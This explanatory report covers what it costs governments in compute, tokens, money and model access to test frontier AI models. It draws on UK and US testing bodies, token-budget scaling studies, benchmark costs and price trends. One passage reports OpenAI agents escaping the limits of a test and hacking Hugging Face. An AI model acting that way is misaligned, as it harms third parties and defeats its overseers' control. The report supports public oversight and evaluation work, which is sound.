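# Government access to compute and models for testing frontier AI

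## Why do governments need computing power and model access to test AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop most of them, and since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test them. These bodies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluations require computing power, money, and permission to access the model. A government may lack any one of these while having enough of the others, and each shortage needs a different remedy. For example, more chips do not help a testing body if the developer refuses it access to the model.

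Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre inside the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and may evaluate these models itself.

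### Chips, tokens and weights

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model on a task is called inference, and each run takes far less compute than training. Testing is mostly inference, so a government can test a model that it could never afford to build.

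Most of this work happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Davies and Vipra (2025) explain in *Computing Commons* that engineers first designed these chips to draw images. They suit AI because they do many calculations at the same time. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips that each join a GPU to an ordinary processor, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, and it performs over 21 billion billion AI calculations a second. According to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a billion people each doing one sum a second on a calculator would need about 665 years to match one second of the machine's work.

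Operators of public computers allocate time in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. Isambard-AI belongs to Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists awards of up to 10,000 or 20,000 GPU-hours, depending on the route, for use within three months. The larger award would keep about nine chips running continuously for three months, or all of Isambard-AI for less than four hours. Startups have requested far more. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), from the government's startup programme Sovereign AI, reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if it never stopped.

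A tester who uses a company's model over the internet pays by the token rather than by the GPU-hour, because the model runs on the developer's own chips. Tokens are the word pieces in which a model reads and writes; "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". A token budget caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Test-time compute is the compute that a finished model uses while working on a task. A model with a larger allowance can try more approaches and check its work.

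A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run or modify the model without going back to its developer. Leading US developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves, while some other developers publish theirs. Anyone with enough chips can test the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking permission. The AI Security Institute found that these two perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

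Many current tests involve agents, which can carry out a task such as opening a booking site and buying a train ticket, while a chatbot only describes how to do it. Agents differ from chatbots partly because of their scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The same model can accomplish more with these than without them, so its test scores depend on its scaffold.

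### Four kinds of testing work

The simplest way for a government to test a model is to give it a set of questions or tasks through the company's interface and score the answers. The tester needs hardly any chips and, if the model is already on sale, only the access any customer has. The main requirement is money, usually a modest amount. Before release, the government needs the developer's agreement to run the same test because it can't yet buy access.

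Finding a model's best performance is harder, because a failed attempt may reflect a poor scaffold or a small token budget rather than the model's limits. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that published a costed plan for CAISI in 2026, evaluators must experiment to find the most effective setup, then read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it brute-forced an answer or failed because the question was flawed. A tester who tries five scaffolds, ten times each, on a hundred tasks pays for 5,000 runs, compared with 100 for a single pass. Of the three resources, this work uses money most, because compute is billed by the token and expert staff have to read the results.

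Studying a model's internals and safeguards mainly requires access to the model. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, set out plans for work ranging from attacks on complete systems to closer examination of individual safeguard components. An outsider can attempt the attacks through the ordinary interface. But to examine one component alone or look at the signals inside the model, testers need the developer to expose them or hand over the weights, however much computing power the testers have.

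A testing body needs its own chips to train or retrain models. It might retrain an open-weight model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or train small models to study how a dangerous tendency arises. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the British team that became AISI, had this kind of work in mind in 2023 when it described Isambard-AI as a machine for "more compute intensive safety research". A testing body does not need to train a frontier model from scratch to check someone else's, and the UK government conceded in its 2025 roadmap that the country's data centres were not built for such training.

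Events in Britain in autumn 2026 showed how separate model access is from the other two resources. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. By 11 October, the White House was reversing a decision to block the British testers, according to press reports relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Neither decision concerned AISI's chips or budget.

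### The case for public capacity

The argument that governments should measure AI themselves predates the testing bodies. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that occasionally consulting experts was too slow a way to get it. The paper compared monitoring AI to tracking inflation, which governments do continuously because they need the figures to manage the economy. There was already a precedent in AI. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems from a range of companies and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

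They predicted that without such capacity, companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to address, surprised policymakers would legislate in a hurry, and private firms would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Their request was modest by later standards. A footnote rules out privileged access to corporate information and limits governments to what an ordinary customer could get.

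Two years later Britain went much further. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He later recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government put an initial £100 million into the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the leading companies pledged to give it priority access to their models. In October Sunak announced a permanent institute because, he said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said these organisations were competing to build the best models quickest, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

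Sunak added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. To judge whether a model gives real help with building a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which facts are still secret. A private company is unlikely to have that knowledge or be allowed to use it.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, the date given in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At the summit, a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. The United States founded its own institute the same year, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its mandate to focus on national security and foreign AI. The UK government said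 in AISI's founding paper that the institute's evaluations would depend on compute and access to frontier systems. It promised AISI priority on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), but access to the systems depended on the companies' goodwill.

Events since then have given the argument about information some support. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, both much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own, the White House hastily assembled a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, by IFP's account. The agency that defends US critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP's explanation of the surprise is plausible. Competition leads developers to keep much of what they know secret, and officials' briefings are infrequent and sanitised. However,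 IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget, which would not by itself have given the agency access to Mythos. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that without insight into development, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release.

### Why not read the developers' reports?

The main objection to government testing is that developers already test their own models, often with more staff and compute than any public body, and private evaluators test some of them too, so a government could read the results and spend its money elsewhere. Supporters of public testing concede part of this. IFP assigns few CAISI staff to evaluating general capabilities because it writes that industry already excels at this. Whittlestone and Clark were content for governments to contract out much of the measuring,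 as long as governments set the objectives and kept the core data and tools.

Readers of a company's test reports have to take them on trust unless someone outside the company can repeat the tests. In 2023, according to the UK government, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most evaluations took place inside the companies, and developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Governments and other outsiders were "unable to verify the results". The problem remained in September 2026. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what confidence the government had in developers' pre-release evaluations and whether voluntary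 commitments were still enough.

Checking developers' results is also hard to do without computing power. One successful repeat can confirm a developer's report that its model can carry out a certain attack, but an outside tester can learn something about a report that the model cannot do so only by trying at least as hard, with equally good scaffolds and equally large token budgets. Reassuring results, which a government has most reason to doubt, are therefore more expensive to verify. This is a reason for governments to have enough public capacity to repeat and extend the most important tests, particularly those that draw on secret knowledge, but not to duplicate everything developers do.

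Public testers also have weaknesses. In November 2026, staff at the US centre were reporting to the White House, and the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Such a body may be independent of the companies but still subject to political influence, and outsiders cannot check findings it does not publish. Good testing also does not guarantee that anyone acts on the results. The British founders gave AISI no say over whether a company releases a model, and Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that a measurement body could have poor links to the officials who make decisions. They advised starting with small pilot projects, each for a specific part of government that had a use for the results.

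## How much computing does a credible test of a frontier model take?

The computing a credible test takes depends on what the tester hopes to conclude, since ruling out an ability takes far more tokens and attempts than demonstrating it. In tests from 2026, a single attempt at a hard task cost from about $10 to $2,600, and a tester makes hundreds or thousands of attempts. Testers spend most of that money on tokens rather than chips.

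### What a small token budget hides

Evaluators used to have good reason to set low token budgets. Agents lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly prolonged failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular from March 2026, showed that this was no longer true of the newest models on cyber tasks.

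AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. A model can't read 50 million tokens at once, so AISI added a compaction tool that lets it keep track of more history.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. If the pattern held, gaining another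 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

AISI acknowledged that it could not separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds', and that it had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely. The study therefore shows that low caps hide some ability, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

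Testers also have to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure starts high because few short runs succeed, falls as the token budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, suggests spending until performance levels off or, where cost matters, until the AI has cost more than a human doing the same work. Both rules suit a tester who wants to know what ordinary criminals could afford. They are weaker guides to what a hostile state might do, since it may be willing to pay ten times the lowest price for a break-in.

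### Longer tasks need larger budgets

In mid-2026 AISI extended the work beyond cybersecurity. *More compute, more capability* summarises the results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical detail. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task five times with one simple scaffold, under caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they learned whether each answer was right.

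AISI expresses part of the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double roughly every three months if its trend were 60% steeper.

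The 14-hour figure should be treated with caution because the longest task in that suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare models over time, even though this understates what they can do. A testing body therefore needs to run some tests at two budgets, a small fixed one to track the trend and a large one to find the limit of what models can do.

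AISI also compared the time a task takes a person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 60% more. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including those that matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack alone.

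AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. These figures rise faster than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a 40-hour task would take only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so five million tokens would become at most 200 million. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, provides better support for a billion tokens. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens in that benchmark on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

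Too little computing can affect a test's result, as shown by "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI built for testing attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes 32 steps from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

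No model AISI tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have wrongly reported that no AI could take over the network. Tests also need repeated attempts, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time fails a single attempt seven times out of ten, and fails five in a row about one time in six. Even ten attempts give an imprecise estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

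Success on this range doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-run company, because the range has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. It's also unclear whether 100 million tokens was enough, because the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress when its budget ran out.

### Where extra tokens add little

On some tests, a larger token budget barely raises scores. Published tests on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, typically allow about 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 10 million, scores rose by 0.3 points. According to AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question without tools can't check its answer this way.

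The software results are similarly mixed. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, but many published software tests already allow more than 1 million. Going beyond the largest budgets in common use raised scores by only 1.3 percentage points on the benchmark TerminalBench, where that budget is 7.3 million tokens, and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where it is 16 million. The gains were about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

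McFadyen and colleagues also found that when models got no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. These runs had tokens left, so a larger token budget would not have helped, though a better scaffold might have.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its measured time horizon on software tasks. This was a preliminary check on one model from November 2025, and it quadrupled the budget, whereas AISI's comparison multiplied it by 20. The result is still consistent with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro. Tens of millions of tokens seem to be enough for ordinary programming tasks, while rebuilding a whole program can use a billion.

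*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on a common system, raises another objection. It compared runs with lower and higher settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence against large budgets than it first appears, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Thinking more at each step also differs from being allowed to keep working for thousands of steps, which is what AISI varied. On six of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

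The effect of a larger budget can differ even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, but that a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks from a company's logs. The difficulty in that test was finding the right evidence.

Returns also diminish within a single long run. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance eventually levels off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents on four benchmarks kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that the gains shrank, and past a certain point starting over helped more than continuing. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that ten shorter attempts overtook one long attempt on SWE-Bench Pro only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million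 tokens, but did so at about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. Past that point, a tester's money is better spent on repeated attempts than on a longer run.

The right budget depends on the model as well. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on circuit design, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A cap that is ample for one model can therefore stop another before it finishes. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking, for each model, whether more compute still lets it complete new tasks. That seems a better standard than any fixed number of tokens, but a tester has to pay for large runs to find out whether smaller ones would have been enough.

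### What whole test suites cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one of the most complete public accounts of what agent tests cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The average was less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. Testing one model cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, and the team left out one combination because it would have cost about $20,000. The scaffold mattered as much as the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

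Most of those results come from a single run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared formats for test results, estimates that eight runs would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites a customer-service test in which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight. A company choosing a customer-service agent needs repeated runs to measure that consistency. Tests for dangerous abilities also need them, to show whether a model succeeds even once, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

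Some tests have an agent train models or run other heavy computations, so the tester must supply chips as well as tokens. The article's estimates below are for one evaluation and assume prices of $2.50 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and $1.50 for the older A10.

| Test | Work involved | Chip time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research problems, up to 8 hours each | 56–336 H100-hours | $140–$840, chips only |
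| The Well | Training one new type of scientific model 80 times | 960 H100-hours | $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | 1,800 A10-hours | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 AI research papers | 240 A10-hours | $9,500 |

A testing body would have little reason to run The Well, which assesses specialised models for physics and biology. RE-Bench and PaperBench are more relevant because they help show whether AI can do AI research. Both need only modest chip time by the standards of public supercomputers. If Isambard-AI's chips matched the H100, one of AIRR's 10,000-hour awards would be enough to run the largest version of RE-Bench about 30 times. Most of PaperBench's cost comes from tokens and grading rather than chips.

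### How much cheaper testing can become

Testers can shrink a static test, a list of questions that a model answers once each, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. Many questions measure the same thing, so a well-chosen few can stand in for the rest. One project cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Testers can also give every model a first round that uses little compute, then test only the strongest in detail.

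Agent tests shrink much less. The best method the article describes keeps only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts solved, which cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task is still a long run whose outcome varies from one attempt to the next. For tests that train models, the article reports no general method that reduces the work.

These savings are also a poor fit for many government purposes, because they preserve the ranking of models, while a testing body often needs to know whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. A filter that drops tasks with low past success rates would have removed "The Last Ones" just before a model solved it.

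Other ways to cut costs do less damage. A tester can try every task with a small budget, then spend more only on the tasks that remain unsolved. Anthropic charged half price for batch processing on its previous generation of models, handling requests together and returning the answers later. Batch processing suits lists of questions better than agents, which need each reply before taking the next step. Sharing complete records of test runs would save other groups from paying to repeat them, though a government can't publish tests that contain secret information.

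AISI is also working on ways to predict the results of tests that use a lot of compute from tests that use little. This could save more compute than any of the other methods, because the success rate often rises smoothly as the budget grows. However, success on a single task can jump suddenly even when the average rises smoothly. The success rate on "The Last Ones" was zero at every budget under 30 million tokens, so a forecaster could have used only the number of completed steps to predict later success.

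*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a different approach, in which testers give an agent a few realistic tasks, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and closely read the record of its work. This takes far fewer runs and can reveal abilities that automated scoring misses, but it requires more expert time and gives little basis for estimating success rates.

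### A full budget, worked through

The token bill for testing one model can be estimated by multiplying five numbers:

total cost = tasks × repeats × cost per run × model versions × scaffolds

Suppose a testing body wants to know how well a new model carries out cyberattacks. It has 100 tasks, somewhat more than the 71 in AISI's study, and runs each five times, as AISI usually does. It tests three versions of the model: an early one, the one the developer intends to release, and one without safeguards. It includes the early version because results can change before release, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The testing body also uses two scaffolds, one simple and one built for the purpose. Evidence is mixed on whether specialised scaffolds improve results. METR found no clear advantage for the specialised coding agents Claude Code and Codex over its own general ones,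 while on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, purpose-built scaffolds beat a general one in 20 of 24 comparisons.

At AISI's average of $10 a run, these 3,000 runs cost $30,000. If every run cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the total would approach $180,000.

Week-long tasks need a new estimate of the cost per run. The estimate here assumes that each run uses one billion tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same input and output prices for Mythos 5.2, a limited-access model built for cyber work.

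The cache price matters most for the calculation. An agent sends much of its history back to the model at every step, and the developer charges far less for text that it has already processed and stored. Two records suggest a realistic mix. baarse, in *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, describes a large programming job on GPT-5.5 in which 98.7% of the input came from the cache. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for a full set of tests, or about one output token for every hundred of input. One billion tokens then break down as follows:

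- 977 million cached input tokens at $0.20 per million cost $195.
- 13 million new input tokens at $8 per million cost $104.
- 10 million output tokens at $40 per million cost $400.

The total is about $700 a run, excluding the surcharge for storing text in the cache. That would add about $26 if the surcharge is still a quarter of the input price, as it was for the previous version. The estimate is consistent with real bills. The programming job cost roughly $600 per billion tokens. Epoch AI paid $251 for a 14-hour run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, and $2,600 for one of its largest runs.

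Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each for its MirrorCode leaderboard, and this example assumes the same. The model versions and scaffolds are the same as in the cyber example.

| | Cyber tasks of up to about 12 hours | Week-long coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 30 |
| Repeats | 5 | 3 |
| Model versions | 3 | 3 |
| Scaffolds | 2 | 2 |
| Total runs | 3,000 | 540 |
| Cost per run | $10 | $700 |
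| Total cost | $30,000 | $378,000 |

The week-long test has less than a fifth as many runs but costs more than 12 times as much. With five repeats instead of three, it would cost $630,000. If every run cost $2,600, the total would be $1.4 million. If every run used the full 10 billion tokens that Epoch AI permits, the total would be about $3.8 million. Without caching, a billion tokens would cost over $8,000, and the whole test about $4.5 million.

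The cyber estimate also depends on AISI's average cost of $10 per run, which comes from older models and includes runs that ended early. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices and with the same mix of tokens, a run that used all 50 million tokens would cost $35, and 3,000 such runs would cost $105,000.

Each total covers one kind of ability in one model. A body that ran the week-long test in four fields on ten models a year would spend about $15 million on tokens if prices stayed the same. It would also need staff to write the tasks, time human experts on them and read the results. A METR staff member wrote in a reply on the discussion thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that long tasks are hard to make and that money is only part of the problem. MirrorCode was meant to supply such tasks, but models had solved part of it before its makers finished building it.

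Long runs also take time, and a larger budget can't easily shorten them. Epoch AI's $2,600 run lasted 19 days. A testing body can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, but within each attempt the agent has to finish one step before starting the next. If a developer gives testers access to its model only a week before release, they can't complete a 19-day run in time.

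## Is testing getting more expensive faster than public budgets grow?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running the best available model on a fixed set of questions has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, which is faster than any public budget is likely to grow. It also estimates that the price of matching a score an earlier model had already reached has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but a testing body has to examine the newest models, so it mostly pays the rising price. Public computing capacity is also growing more slowly than the industry's. However, the sums are still small enough for a well-funded testing body to afford for some years if it chooses its tests carefully.

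### One benchmark, two price trends

In January 2025, a new version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) give this example of a wider trend in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

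The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

The best model can still cost more to run than the best model a year earlier, because it often gets its higher score by using many more tokens. In an illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls 10-fold, but the next small gain in performance takes 100 times as much computing, so running the best model costs 10 times as much as before.

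A testing body can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, as a company happy with last year's performance can, because the cheaper model's results would not show what the new model can do.

### How the price estimates were made

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used archived web pages from Artificial Analysis to find the lowest available price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They took each model's score and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's benchmark data, then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running each test once. They counted every price change as a new data point, so their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 points from 93 models. They had 109 points for problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and only 21 for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

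Newer models tend to have both different prices and better scores, so the team used a regression to separate the two:

log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error

The coefficient of interest, β2, measures how fast the price changes for a given score. With natural logarithms and time in years, the price is multiplied by e^β2 each year, so a 5.3-fold yearly fall corresponds to a β2 of about −1.67. The logit of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 75% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 75%.

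The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose the newer model. The remaining models appear in the table as "best-value models".

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
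| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

SWE-bench Verified most resembles the agent tasks that governments care about, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Its estimate for best-value models is based on 13 data points, and the interval includes 1, so the price may not have fallen.

Part of the fall comes from technical progress and part from competition. To separate them, the team looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any hosting company can offer them. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. After allowing for cheaper chips, the team attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. That part could continue for years, whereas companies can cut their profit margins only so far. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils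 H. Lehr says investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so some of the fall may reflect subsidies rather than lower costs.

The estimate that frontier costs rise 3- to 18-fold a year is less certain than the estimate for falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues based it on the models that held the record on each benchmark, and had only seven for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the others. Their data also cover the arrival of reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long chains of thought before answering. That increase may not repeat at the same rate. Across all the models in the sample, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, although running it on a few models cost thousands of dollars.

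Costs can't keep rising 18-fold a year, the top of the range, for long. At that rate, a run that costs $10 today would cost about $58,000 in three years, and few customers would pay that for work a person could do for less. A threefold yearly rise seems more reasonable to plan for, though the study doesn't cover the newer, longer agent tasks, whose costs may rise faster.

Some economists would also dispute how fast the price of fixed performance is falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year. One likely reason for the difference from Roodman and Bye's estimate is that they follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster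 than token prices fell.

Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Some were flagged as contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the estimated yearly price change by about two-thirds. The direction of the trend is therefore much better established than its speed.

### What an hour of agent work costs

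The philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart of how AI agents' performance rises with spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. He took tasks that an agent completes half the time and divided the agent's cost by the time a person would need. At their most economical, the agents cost between about $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached about $350 an hour. More capable models also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

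These figures are probably too high. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older, unusually expensive model. The calculation also uses the spending cap for each task. The cap must be high enough for the longest tasks an agent solves, but most successful runs cost much less. In METR's data, GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed, but it needed a cap of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The actual cost of recent frontier models on tasks they complete is about 3% of the cost of a person, and this share shows no upward trend.

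A tester's costs fall somewhere between these two measures, because testers also pay for failed runs, some of which continue until they hit the cap. The dispute also matters less to testers than to businesses, because testing agents at the limit of their abilities would become more expensive even if the cost per hour of human work stayed the same. METR's data since 2024 suggest that agents' time horizons double about every three months, or grow 16-fold a year. At a constant hourly cost, testing would then cost 16 times as much each year, because the tasks would be 16 times as long. AISI found that tokens rise somewhat more slowly than task length, which would reduce the increase to between 7- and 16-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' benchmark prices are separate evidence of rapidly rising costs at the frontier.

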